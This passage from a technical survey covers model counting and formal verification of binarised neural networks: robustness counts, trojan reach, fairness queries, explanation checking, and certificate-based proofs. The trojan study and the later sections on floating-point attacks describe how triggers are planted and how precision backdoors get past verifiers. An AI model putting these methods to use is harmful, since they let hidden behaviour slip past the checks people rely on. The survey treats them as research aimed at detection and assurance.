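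The sizes of the diagrams suggest why. On the images where NPAQ also finished within four flips, this network had no violations, and its diagrams averaged 3,901 nodes. The formula for a cardinality constraint gives 3,902 nodes for the region alone, so the network added nothing to the diagram. The network with 100 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons had about a million violations per image at four flips. Its diagrams averaged 625,142 nodes for a region of 4.1 million images, about one for every six or seven images. Diagrams therefore seem to work best when violations are absent or rare, which is also when random sampling is least useful.

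Once a diagram exists, counting on it is quick. In every group of queries, the average counting time was below five seconds, even with the slower of the two BDD packages. The same diagrams also give the number of images assigned to each wrong class, so further questions about a region can be answered with little extra computation.

### Exact and approximate counts on the same queries

Zhang and colleagues ran their exact tool and NPAQ on 360 robustness queries, covering four networks, 30 images per network and budgets of two, three and four flips. An image counts as a violation if the network's prediction for it differs from its prediction for the original image. This definition matches NPAQ's but differs from the one in the 2021 paper. With a limit of eight hours per query, the exact tool solved all 360 and NPAQ solved 294. Of NPAQ's 66 failures, 64 were on the deep network with 784 inputs.

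On the queries that both solved, the exact tool was faster on average in every group. But its lead shrank quickly as the region grew. These are the average times for the network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons:

| Budget | NPAQ | Exact, one worker | Exact, 39 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 flips | 317 s | 0.8 s | 1.2 s |
| 3 flips | 1,143 s | 34 s | 2.4 s |
| 4 flips | 4,090 s | 576 s | 38 s |

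Each extra flip multiplied the time of NPAQ, the approximate counter, by about 3.6 and the exact tool's one-worker time by 17 or more. If its trend continued, NPAQ would take about four hours at five flips. In the separate test on ten images, the exact tool took 3.9 hours at five flips. For larger regions around an image of this size, NPAQ would probably be faster.

The exact counts also provide a check on the approximate ones. All 294 of NPAQ's estimates were within 20% of the true count, much closer than its guarantee requires.

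### Learning a diagram by asking questions

The first exact counts for BNNs came from a method that treats the network largely as a black box. Shih and co-authors adapted an algorithm that learns a diagram from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the network's output on one input. For an equivalence query, a SAT solver checks whether the current diagram matches the network on the whole region. If it doesn't, the solver returns an input on which they differ, and the algorithm adjusts the diagram.

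According to Zhang and colleagues, learning a diagram with n nodes over m variables takes n equivalence queries and 6n² + n·log m membership queries. For a diagram of 12,297 nodes, that is over 12,000 calls to the solver and more than 900 million runs of the network.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on a network from the earlier work. It has 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, and it distinguishes the digits 0 and 8 with 94% accuracy. Three images served as starting points, including a drawing of a smiling face that the network classifies as a 0:

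| Image | No violation up to | Budget compared | Learned diagram | Direct diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 5 flips | 7 flips | 2,210 s | 0.01 s |
| Digit 8 | 4 flips | 7 flips | 3,231 s | 0.03 s |
| Smile | 1 flip | 5 flips | 25,645 s | 0.09 s |

The second column follows from the diagram sizes, since a one-node diagram means every input in the region gets the same class. On the smile, learning timed out at six flips, while direct construction took a quarter of a second.

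In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) use compilation instead of learning. They compile each neuron with a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, whose running time depends on the numerical size of the weights. This suits neurons with small integer weights, because the running total of the weighted inputs then has few possible values. They represent the whole network as a BDD or a sentential decision diagram (SDD). An SDD branches on conditions over groups of variables instead of one variable at a time, and it can be much smaller than a BDD.

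A compiled diagram of the full network can also be used to analyse all inputs at once. For example, Shi and colleagues consider the network's expected robustness. An input's robustness is the smallest number of flips that changes its class, and expected robustness is the average over all inputs. In the three-input network, changing the output takes two flips for 000 and one for each of the other seven inputs, so the expected robustness is 9/8.

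In a case study on handwritten digits, two networks had very high accuracy but very different levels of robustness, a difference that test accuracy would not have revealed. Averaging robustness over all inputs has a drawback, because most bit patterns look nothing like a digit.

### Exact counters for linear inequalities

Two linear inequalities describe a neuron without auxiliary variables. A counter that accepts such inequalities could therefore count a BNN's inputs exactly without clauses. It wouldn't need projection, because the inputs determine every other variable.

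*Engineering an Exact Pseudo-Boolean Model Counter* (Yang and Meel, 2023) presents PBCount, the first exact counter of this kind. PBCount uses algebraic decision diagrams, which are like BDDs but can have any number at a leaf. It compiles each inequality into a diagram that equals 1 where the inequality holds and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two diagrams gives 1 only where both inequalities hold. Once PBCount has multiplied in every inequality that contains a given variable, it sums over that variable's two values, which removes the variable from the diagram. When no variables are left, the remaining number is the count.

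PBCount solved 1,513 of 3,473 problems within an hour each, compared with 1,013 for GPMC, the best counter that worked from clauses. The typical auction problem in this set had 91 variables and nine inequalities. Translating it into clauses produced about 42,000 variables and 77,000 clauses.

Its successors add features and speed:

- PBCount2, from Yang and Meel (2024), in *Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting*, supports projected counts and can reuse work when a user adds or removes an inequality. It first eliminates the variables outside the projection set by asking whether either value works, then sums over the rest. The order matters. For the formula x ⇔ y, the projected count over x is 2, but summing over x first would give 1.
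- PBMC uses search with stored results instead. It solved 1,849 of 3,500 problems, against 1,773 for PBCount and 1,508 for the tool from *PBCounter* (2023).

PBCount, PBCount2 and PBMC were proposed for general use, but their experiments cover sensor placement, auctions and knapsack problems, not neural networks. Yang and Meel name BNNs as a natural application of PBCount.

Equal coefficients should help PBCount because they make a single inequality easy to compile. In one test with 30 variables, changing all the coefficients to 1 cut its time from about seven seconds to less than a hundredth of a second. But fully connected layers are likely to slow it down, because it gains much of its speed from removing variables early. Every neuron in such a layer depends on every input, so no input can be summed out until the diagrams of all the neurons in the first layer have been multiplied together.

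PBMC may not keep its advantage on binarised networks either. With an older rule for choosing the next variable, it solved 1,772 problems, one fewer than PBCount. The new rule uses the size of each variable's coefficients and made no difference on the sensor problems, where all coefficients are 1 or −1. In a fully connected first layer, it would give every input the same score, although it could still favour the neurons' outputs.

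The closest evidence on BNNs is the comparison in the previous section, where GPMC, working from clauses, solved far fewer queries than the best approximate counter. On its own benchmarks, PBCount beat GPMC, so an obvious next experiment is to run PBCount on the BNN queries.

### Inputs, width and dense connections

The size of the region is the most visible limit. With 39 workers, BNNQuanalyst solved 119 of 120 queries at four flips, but only 95 at five. More inputs also enlarge the region, because a larger image has more neighbours at the same distance. When the query covered the full input space, even 64 inputs were too many.

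Wider layers also make counting slower. With 100 inputs and five flips, doubling a single hidden layer from 50 to 100 neurons raised the average time on 39 workers from 84 to 734 seconds. The effect of depth is less clear. Adding a second layer of 20 neurons to the 50-neuron network reduced the time to 50 seconds, and the four-layer network with 784 inputs was far easier than the one with a single layer of 100 neurons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer is probably the main factor. But the experiment can't fully separate the effects of width and robustness, because each network was trained separately and the four-layer one also had far fewer violations.

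Dense connections make counting even harder for search-based counters. In a fully connected layer, fixing some of the inputs doesn't split the problem into independent parts, because every undecided neuron still depends on all the remaining inputs. The counter can reuse a stored result only if every undecided neuron has the same gap as before. The high treewidth of such layers also suggests that counting will be hard, and Yang, Lai and Meel note that methods based on tree decompositions may be less effective when constraints are long or share many variables. Sparse networks should be easier in all these respects, but the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments have no zero weights.

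The problem is even harder for networks that use more than one bit per value. *QVIP* (2022) verifies such networks through integer programming, and argues that decision diagrams can hardly be extended to them because there are too many possible values.

Recent work on BNNs, such as *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), has focused more on approximate counting. Exact counting is most clearly useful on small regions with few or no violations, and on small networks where it can provide reference counts for testing approximate counters.

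## What have counts shown about trained networks, and what do they leave out?

Counts on small BNNs have shown that training against attacks can leave a network with more bad inputs than before. They have also shown that a planted trigger's success on test images poorly predicts its success on other inputs, and that changing one sensitive attribute alters about a fifth of predictions on census records. All three counts weight every bit string in the query equally. Most bit strings look nothing like a real image or person, so the counts describe the function a network computes better than they describe its behaviour in use.

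### Bad inputs near an image

For 30 random test images of shrunken digits, Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ, their approximate counter, to estimate how many nearby images each of four networks classifies differently from the original. The table gives the average share. The first flip column covers the 5,051 images within two flips, including the original, and the others cover images at exactly the stated distance.

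| Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% |

These networks are fragile even without an attacker. For the first network, a random change to at most two of the 100 pixels alters the answer about one time in nine.

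Baluta and colleagues conclude that the first network has the fewest bad inputs at every distance up to five flips, and that the largest and most accurate network has the most. Their figures support both claims only at exactly five flips. At shorter distances, the network with 100 and 50 neurons has the fewest and the one with 50 and 20 has the most. The largest network's result at five flips is an average over only 13 images, because NPAQ ran out of time on the other 17.

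### Two defences that often backfired

The next experiment tested two ways of training networks to resist attacks. Both use the fast gradient sign method, which changes an input in the direction that most increases the network's error, here by at most two pixels. The first defence generates the changed images once and retrains the network on them and the original training set. The second generates new ones throughout retraining and replaces half of each batch with them. The table gives the average number of bad inputs within two flips, after one and five passes through the training data (epochs).

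| Hidden neurons | No defence | First defence, epochs 1 and 5 | Second defence, epochs 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 561 | 942, 776 | 615, 960 |
| 50, 20 | 789 | 1,063, 1,249 | 664, 932 |
| 100, 50 | 518 | 639, 431 | 961, 804 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 664 | 607, 890 | 549, 619 |

Eleven of the 16 retrained networks have more estimated bad inputs than the undefended one, a pattern that earlier work on BNNs had suggested. NPAQ's default guarantee is too loose to establish any of these differences. The largest ratio here is 1.86, but each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, so two equal counts could give estimates that differ by a factor of 3.24.

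If every estimate is within 20% of the true count, as in Zhang and colleagues' later comparison, then any ratio above 1.5 reflects a real difference. Five of the 11 increases are that large, but none of the five decreases is. Running each network on all 5,051 images, which takes a few milliseconds, would have removed the doubt by giving exact counts. Even exact counts would rest on only 30 images and one training run per setting, so the experiment shows that these defences can backfire, but not how often.

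Baluta and colleagues also suggest that such results can refute the claim that BNNs are intrinsically more robust than other networks. This experiment can't do so, since it compares BNNs only with other BNNs.

### How far a trojan reaches

For the trojan study, Baluta and colleagues picked hidden neurons at random and used gradient descent to find a trigger pattern that maximised their outputs. They then retrained the network to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present and the correct label otherwise. They did this for four architectures and five target digits, saving each network after 1, 10 and 30 epochs. With the trigger in place, 96 pixels remain free, and NPAQ estimated how many of the 2⁹⁶ possible images receive the target label. Here are five of the 60 networks:

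| Hidden neurons | Target digit | Epoch | Success on test images | Success on all images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 77.7% | 0.19% |
| 100, 50 | 0 | 30 | 76.3% | 8.4% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 4 | 30 | 82.5% | 0.82% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 30 | 12.0% | 25.4% |

The two measures can differ by a factor of 400, in either direction. An attacker who chose among the three saved copies of a network by their success on test images would pick the copy with the highest overall share in 10 of the 20 cases, compared with about seven by choosing at random.

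The overall share is hard to interpret as a measure of the attack because Baluta and colleagues give no counts for the untampered networks. A network with no trojan that divided all images evenly among ten digits would give any target label to 10% of them, and the share is below 10% in 32 of the 55 networks that NPAQ finished. In addition, almost all of the 2⁹⁶ images are noise, and an attacker who plans to stamp the trigger on real handwritten digits would care mainly about the test images.

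### One changed attribute

The fairness study uses the Adult data, which has 48,842 census records with 14 attributes each. The networks use these attributes to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each query covers pairs of inputs that differ only in one sensitive attribute. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the predicted income rises and the percentage for which it falls.

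| Hidden neurons | Married to divorced: rises, falls | Female to male: rises, falls | White to black: rises, falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0, 10.8 | 9.1, 2.1 | 5.6, 9.2 |
| 50, 20 | 4.1, 20.1 | 18.7, 6.6 | 14.3, 8.6 |
| 100, 50 | 4.4, 21.9 | 9.3, 12.1 | 6.2, 18.6 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 3.8, 13.8 | 5.8, 10.2 | 5.8, 10.4 |

On average, the prediction stays the same for 81% of pairs. The direction of the effect varies among networks trained on the same data. Changing female to male raises predicted income more often than it lowers it in two networks, and does the opposite in the other two. Changing the race attribute from white to black mostly lowers predicted income in three networks and mostly raises it in one.

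Baluta and colleagues write that divorce moves predictions from low to high income in all four networks. Their figures show the reverse, if the columns mean the same as they do for gender and race.

These queries also provide a check on the counter, because NPAQ estimated the shares of unchanged, rising and falling predictions separately, and the true shares must add up to 100%. In the 12 cases, the estimates add up to between 98.4% and 103.1%, although errors in opposite directions could partly cancel.

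### Counting the exceptions to an explanation

Model counting can also test what other software reports about a classifier. ANCHOR, a widely known explanation tool, takes one prediction and returns a rule, such as "white and male" for a prediction of high income. It also reports a heuristic estimate of the rule's precision, the share of inputs fitting the rule that receive the same prediction.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, used counts to check rules that heuristic methods offer as explanations of a network's predictions. They trained BNNs with about 25 neurons per layer on three datasets: the Adult records, loan applications, and records of people released from prison, with reoffending as the outcome. For each rule, they joined formulas for the network, the rule and the set of valid inputs. An approximate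 counter estimated how many inputs satisfy all three formulas and how many of those also receive the prediction being explained. The rule's precision is the second number divided by the first.

ANCHOR's average reported precision over 300 inputs per dataset was above 0.99. The table gives the average difference between the precision ANCHOR reported and the precision found by counting. The last column covers only inputs that also match the original input on at least half of the features the rule leaves open.

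| Data | Network accuracy | Difference, all valid inputs | Difference, similar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 83% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Reoffending | 63% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 82% | 0.34 | 0.20 |

If nearly all the differences are overestimates, as the paper's conclusion suggests, a typical rule for the Adult data holds for about 65% of the inputs that fit it, not 99%.

Some of the difference may come from the definition of precision. ANCHOR's definition averages over a distribution of inputs, while the count weights every valid input equally, so the two agree only if that distribution is uniform. If ANCHOR samples from a distribution closer to the real data, its estimate could be accurate for that distribution and still disagree with the count. The smaller differences for similar inputs show how much the result depends on which inputs the query includes.

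According to the paper, random sampling is very efficient when all inputs are valid. Counting is meant for cases where the formula for valid inputs excludes so many bit strings that random draws rarely satisfy it.

A follow-up paper, *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), applied a yes-or-no test to explanations of another kind of classifier, an ensemble of decision trees with 50 trees per class. It calls an explanation optimistic if some input fits it but receives a different prediction. Of ANCHOR's explanations, 80.5% were optimistic on the Adult data, 99.4% on the reoffending data and 3.0% on the loan data. For LIME, ANCHOR's predecessor, the figures were 61.3%, 94.1% and 24.0%. ANCHOR did best on the loan data in both studies. The yes-or-no test is stricter than counting, because one exception among millions of inputs is enough to make an explanation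 optimistic.

### When every bit string has the same weight

A count translates into a probability only if every input is equally likely. Baluta and colleagues state this assumption and leave other distributions to future work.

The assumption matters most for queries over the whole input space. The Adult records contain both a marital status and a household role such as "husband", so a query that changes only "married" to "divorced" can produce a divorced person whose role is still "husband". Such pairs count as much as pairs that describe millions of people. The 81% figure is a share of feature combinations, and the share of real people whose prediction would stay the same could be higher or lower.

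Discretisation also affects how much weight different inputs have in the count. Baluta and colleagues divide each numerical attribute, such as age, into groups, and every group has equal weight however many people or years it covers. Splitting one age group in two would double its total weight and could change the count, even if the network treated both halves identically.

Restricting the query to small changes around a real image removes most of the implausible inputs, but an ordinary count still treats the remaining images equally, and they may not be equally likely. Of the 79.4 million images within five flips of a 100-pixel binary image, 95% differ from it in exactly five pixels. If noise flips each pixel independently with probability 1%, however, 92% of noisy images have at most two flips, so the ordinary count consists mostly of images that would almost never occur.

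Separate counts for each distance solve this particular problem. If Vⱼ is the number of violations at exactly j flips and p is the chance that a pixel flips, the probability of a violation is

Σⱼ Vⱼ · pʲ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ

Real images also vary in ways that this formula ignores. Handwritten strokes shift, tilt and thicken, which changes many neighbouring pixels together.

### Counting with weights

A weighted counter adds up the weights of the solutions instead of counting each as one. In the simplest version, each input bit is independently true with its own probability, and an input's weight is the product of the probabilities of its bit values.

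Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020), in *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality*, turn this problem into ordinary counting. If bit x should be true with probability p/q, they add a few new variables, with clauses that allow exactly p settings of those variables when x is true and q − p when x is false. Each input then appears in the count in proportion to its weight. Dividing the final count by the product of all the q's gives the probability.

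For example, the three-input network from the earlier sections outputs 1 for the inputs 011, 101 and 111, so its unweighted share is 3/8. If each input bit is instead true with probability 2/3, one new variable aᵢ per bit is enough to encode the weights. The clause (xᵢ ∨ aᵢ) allows aᵢ two values if xᵢ is true and only one if xᵢ is false. The inputs 011 and 101 then each extend to four solutions and 111 extends to eight. The total is 16, and dividing by 3³ gives 16/27, or about 59%. Adding the weights directly, 4/27 + 4/27 + 8/27, gives the same result.

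For other probabilities, the construction needs a formula with exactly k solutions over m variables. The binary digits of k determine how the variables are joined in a chain, with "or" for each 1 and "and" for each 0. For k = 10 and m = 4, the binary form is 1010 and the formula is a₁ ∨ (a₂ ∧ a₃). Eight solutions have a₁ true. The other two have a₁ false and both a₂ and a₃ true, with a₄ either true or false.

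An earlier method handled only fractions whose denominator is a power of two, so with two extra bits it had to round 2/3 to 3/4. This changes the weight of a false bit from 1/3 to 1/4. Over the 66 bits of a census query, the error can reach a factor of (4/3)⁶⁶, or about 176 million.

Dudek and colleagues ran both methods on NPAQ's 1,056 formulas, after removing 126 that have no solutions. Each query had eight hours.

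| Probability that a bit is true | Solved by the new method | Solved by the rounding method |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for every bit | 622 | 489 |
| Random for each bit, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 394 | 108 |

The new method keeps the guarantee of the unweighted counter it uses, but more complicated weights need more variables and make the counting slower. Dudek and colleagues say it currently works well only with up to about 100 input bits and weights of up to about three decimal places.

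Neither set of weights came from data, so the experiment measured speed and precision but not how often any network fails on realistic inputs. Independent bits would be a crude model of such inputs because they can't represent correlations, such as neighbouring pixels tending to have the same colour or husbands tending to be married. Extra clauses can rule out impossible combinations, as NPAQ does with unused codes for race, but they can't make a possible combination rare.

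### What doesn't fit into a formula

Counting also requires a precise description of the valid inputs and of the property. This is often easy for tables of categorical data. Narodytska and colleagues list three natural choices for the set of valid inputs: every combination of features, combinations close to a given one, and combinations that meet a user's stated preferences. They acknowledge that images may have no such description and leave the problem open.

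Nobody has a propositional formula for "this picture shows a handwritten seven". Robustness queries do without one by assuming that an image close to a seven is still a seven. This assumption is reasonable for one or two flipped pixels out of 784. It is less reliable for five out of 100, where the flips may remove part of a thin stroke. The count would then include images that people would also classify differently.

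### Small networks and ordinary ones

The networks in these studies are tiny compared with ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million parameters. Narodytska's lecture slides, *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, list the limits of logical methods as under 200,000 parameters for yes-or-no queries with very small perturbations, under 51,000 for approximate counts and under 10,000 for compilation into decision diagrams. Later tools have passed some of these limits. The exact counts in the previous section include a network with more than 78,000 weights, although they cover only a few flips around each image.

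Training can greatly shrink the formula that encodes a network, so the network's nominal size doesn't fully determine how hard it is to analyse. In the slides, Narodytska describes a BNN with about 600,000 parameters that classifies digits on picture backgrounds. Setting small weights to zero, penalising large ones and encouraging each neuron to keep the same output for all permitted inputs left 34,000 non-zero parameters. The number of clauses fell from about 3 million to 50,000, and accuracy rose from 74% to about 80%. The tests checked only whether a bad input exists, but a smaller formula should also make counting easier.

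The difference in kind between BNNs and real-valued networks is harder to remove. A count for a BNN applies only to that network, and a real-valued network trained on the same data computes a different function. The results are directly useful where the BNN is the deployed system, as on the small devices engineers build them for. Elsewhere, they serve as test cases for methods that may or may not scale.

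### Counting without binarisation

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) extend counting to real-valued networks, defining the task as counting the inputs that violate a safety property. They argue that a yes-or-no answer contains too little information for choosing between models, improving training, or shielding (overriding a network's unsafe outputs while it runs). The problem is #P-complete, like counting the solutions of a formula. They give an exact method and a faster randomised one that returns a bound on the count, correct with a provable probability. A bound is weaker than an estimate with error limits on both sides, and its usefulness depends on how close it is to the true count.

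Baluta's later work returned to sampling. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents PROVERO, a verifier that only needs to draw independent samples from the inputs the property covers. It doesn't need a formula for the network, so it can test networks far too large to encode. Its claims that a property holds with some probability follow from the laws of probability.

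The samples can come from any source of realistic inputs, which avoids the problem of weighting all inputs equally. The limits of sampling described in the earlier section on approximate counting still apply, so this method cannot reliably detect extremely rare failures.

### Proofs or best estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI systems safe, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* bases its argument initially on an experiment by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a simple task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but requires the longest proof. Proofs that exploit the network's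 structure are shorter but give looser bounds.

ARC thinks this trade-off becomes prohibitive as networks grow. A proof has to account for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those with no real role in the network's behaviour. Each interaction adds an error term that the proof must bound in the worst case. The linear relaxations of BNNs in the section on solvers showed a similar pattern, with looser bounds on the largest network than on the smallest.

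ARC also points out that a lack of structure is hard to prove. Most mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, because nothing suggests otherwise, but nobody has proved it. ARC therefore proposes "heuristic explanations", in which the estimator assumes there is no structure until someone points some out, and then revises the estimate.

One of ARC's examples is an eight-input circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that always outputs true. Someone who knew only that the last gate is an "or" would estimate that 75% of inputs give true. Taking the pattern of "not" gates into account raises the estimate to 78%, and noticing that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other raises it to 100%. A model counter would return 256 out of 256 even if nobody had noticed how the two halves are related.

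A formal guarantee is attractive mainly because it covers structure that nobody has found. A trojan is one example, and an estimate that assumes there is none could be badly wrong. ARC's response is to build the explanation while the network trains, so that the explanation can account for a backdoor as it forms. Narodytska and colleagues instead call for more formal methods, because ANCHOR's heuristic estimates of precision were often too high.

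The BNN results don't settle this disagreement. Solvers have proved robustness for networks with tens of thousands of neurons, which shows that worst-case reasoning can go well beyond toy examples. But those networks were trained to be easy to verify, which made them somewhat less accurate, and the proofs covered only small changes to single images. ARC's doubts are about complex behaviour in much larger networks.

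ARC has since adopted a more measurable goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that, for any network, some algorithm given an explanation of the network's structure should be able to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. For example, if a failure requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling needs about 10¹⁸ runs to see it, while an algorithm that uses this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

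Two of the problems ARC reports having solved are close to those of this field. One is estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random CNF formula. The other is estimating how often a random point lies on the positive side of all of several random planes, which is a continuous version of how often several random neurons all output true. At the time of the post, ARC had not published these results, and its work on trained networks covered only part of a two-layer case.

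Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. With a budget of a million runs and a true share of failures of 2⁻⁴⁰, the permitted error is about a thousand times that share. ARC expects its methods to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, which it believes trained networks have. Its accuracy target is an average over random cases, whereas a hashing-based counter's guarantee applies to each formula it finishes counting.

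## How can a verifier's answer be checked?

Anyone can check a claimed bad input by running it through the network. If a solver reports that no bad input exists, or a counter reports how many there are, a few test runs can't confirm the answer. The solver or counter has to supply a proof that a simpler and more reliable program can check. Such proofs have existed for both solving and counting on BNNs since 2025, but they start from the network's constraints rather than the trained network.

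### Where errors can enter

- The encoding can describe a different network. Wrong rounding for a negative scale or one-way clauses for a hidden neuron would have this effect.
- The solver can have bugs. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, found one in how CryptoMiniSat handled parity constraints. The solver's usual random tests could not have exposed it.
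- The counter can have bugs too. The same group found that ApproxMC drew slightly biased random bits and that certain random seeds could send it into an infinite loop. One step of the published analysis also needed ε ≤ 1, a condition missing from the original proof.
- The verifier or the deployed network can round numbers in ways that the proof ignores.

Wrong answers also turn up in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 437 results from one tool, SobolBox, that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. Such totals can overstate the number of wrong answers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that the scoring penalised two tools for small deviations from the output format, although they had identified the right answers.

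### Adversarial examples for "verified" networks

Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so a sum can depend on the precision and on the order of the terms. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right, gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which can't represent 2²⁴ + 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to refute MIPVerify, an exact verifier for real-valued networks. Their attack has three steps:

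1. Take an image that the verifier declares robust and darken it until it is only just robust, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth of its original brightness would change the verdict.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image on which the correct class has almost the smallest lead.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image, keeping those that reduce the lead, until the running code gives a wrong class.

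The attack was tested on 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images, each with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Each success is a counterexample to a claimed proof. But the attack uses images chosen to be at the edge of robustness, so the 82 cases don't show how often the verifier is wrong about ordinary images.

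Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger budget than the one claimed, because no fixed margin is guaranteed to cover the error, and an attacker who supplies the network can make the error larger.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks of that kind. A neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ detects the machine's precision and can switch on a backdoor. One of their MNIST networks had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested caught the precision backdoor. More careful arithmetic inside the verifier wouldn't help, because the backdoor switches on only in the deployed network, not in the ideal real-valued one.

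Analysing the deployed program code directly is possible but still difficult. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the software verifier CBMC gave the wrong verdict on 121 of 912 tasks in one setting. In the same setting, another software verifier, ESBMC, gave no wrong verdicts but ran out of time or memory on 750.

### What a BNN avoids, and what it doesn't

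The weighted sum in a binarised neuron is a whole number. Single-precision floating point represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so the order of addition does not change the result unless a neuron has more than about 16.8 million inputs. This removes the main source of the errors above.

The thresholds still come from real-valued parameters, so rounding can make the encoding differ from the deployed network. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights of +1, a bias of −0.1, μ = 0.2, γ = 0.3 and α = σ = 1, and that the encoder and the deployed code both use double precision. The encoder follows the formulas for T and D, gets D = 1 and encodes the neuron as "or". When exactly one input is +1, the weighted sum is 0 and the deployed code computes −0.1 − 0.2 + 0.3. The result is about −5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero, so the deployed neuron outputs −1 and therefore computes "and".

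Trained constants will rarely cause this problem, and it is easy to rule out. The deployed network can use the integer thresholds directly. Alternatively, a tester can run the deployed normalisation code on every possible sum and compare the output with the formula. A neuron with n inputs has only n + 1 possible sums, and checking the 400 internal neurons of the largest network that Baluta and colleagues encode takes 50,400 evaluations. The rounding of input pixels and the comparison of class scores need similar checks.

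### Proofs that a small program can check

One way to gain confidence in a solver is to prove its code correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature neural network verifier, which is a large library that runs on several platforms. The alternative is for the solver to output a certificate with each answer, which a separate checker tests. A bug in the solver can cause the check to fail, but a correct checker won't accept a false answer.

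For real-valued networks, the certificate can be a set of multipliers for linear inequalities. For example, with multipliers of 1, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 add up to x + y ≤ 2, which contradicts x + y ≥ 3. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such certificates to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 180 queries. The solver split its proofs into cases, and the check failed on 77 of these cases, although the final answers were correct.

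The checker can also make rounding errors. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating point, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) instead develops a checker and a machine-checked proof that its core reasoning is correct. The organisers of the 2025 competition still describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

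SAT solvers have produced certificates for years, and their proofs need no real numbers. But the standard proof format has no rule for neurons, so solvers such as MiniSatCS, which handle neurons directly, couldn't certify their results.

### A proof with neurons and parities

Yang and colleagues added the missing rules in four stages:

1. The input file lists each neuron as a set of literals, a threshold and an output. It can also contain ordinary clauses and parity constraints.
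2. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, searches for a solution. When a neuron forces a value or causes a conflict that the solver needs for learning, the solver writes out the responsible literals as a clause and records which neuron implies it.
3. A translator adds hints that show which earlier lines each step uses.
4. A checker goes through the steps one by one. A machine-checked proof covers this program down to its machine code.

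Nobody has to trust the solver or the translator, because a mistake in either can only produce a proof that the checker rejects.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the format with five constraints on four variables. The clauses are (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) and (¬x₄). The parity constraint requires an odd number of x₁, x₂ and x₃ to be true, and the neuron is x₄ ⇔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2). The proof that they have no common solution takes seven steps:

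| Step | New clause | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ | If x₁ and x₃ were true, the neuron would make x₄ true |
| 2 | x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ | If x₂ were false and x₃ true, the neuron would make x₄ true |
| 3 | ¬x₃ | If x₃ were true, steps 1 and 2 would make x₁ false and x₂ true, which violates the first clause |
| 4 | ¬x₁ | Step 3 and the second clause |
| 5 | ¬x₂ | Step 4 and the first clause |
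| 6 | x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ | The parity constraint excludes zero true variables |
| 7 | the empty clause | Steps 3 to 6 contradict each other |

To check step 1, the checker assumes that the new clause is false, so x₁ and x₃ are true. It then counts the neuron's true literals and finds two, which contradicts ¬x₄. With clauses alone, a neuron with 100 inputs would need thousands of lines before the proof could begin.

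Yang and colleagues had to turn off one of the solver's simplifications, which replaces a variable in a neuron with an equivalent one, because the format has no step for it.

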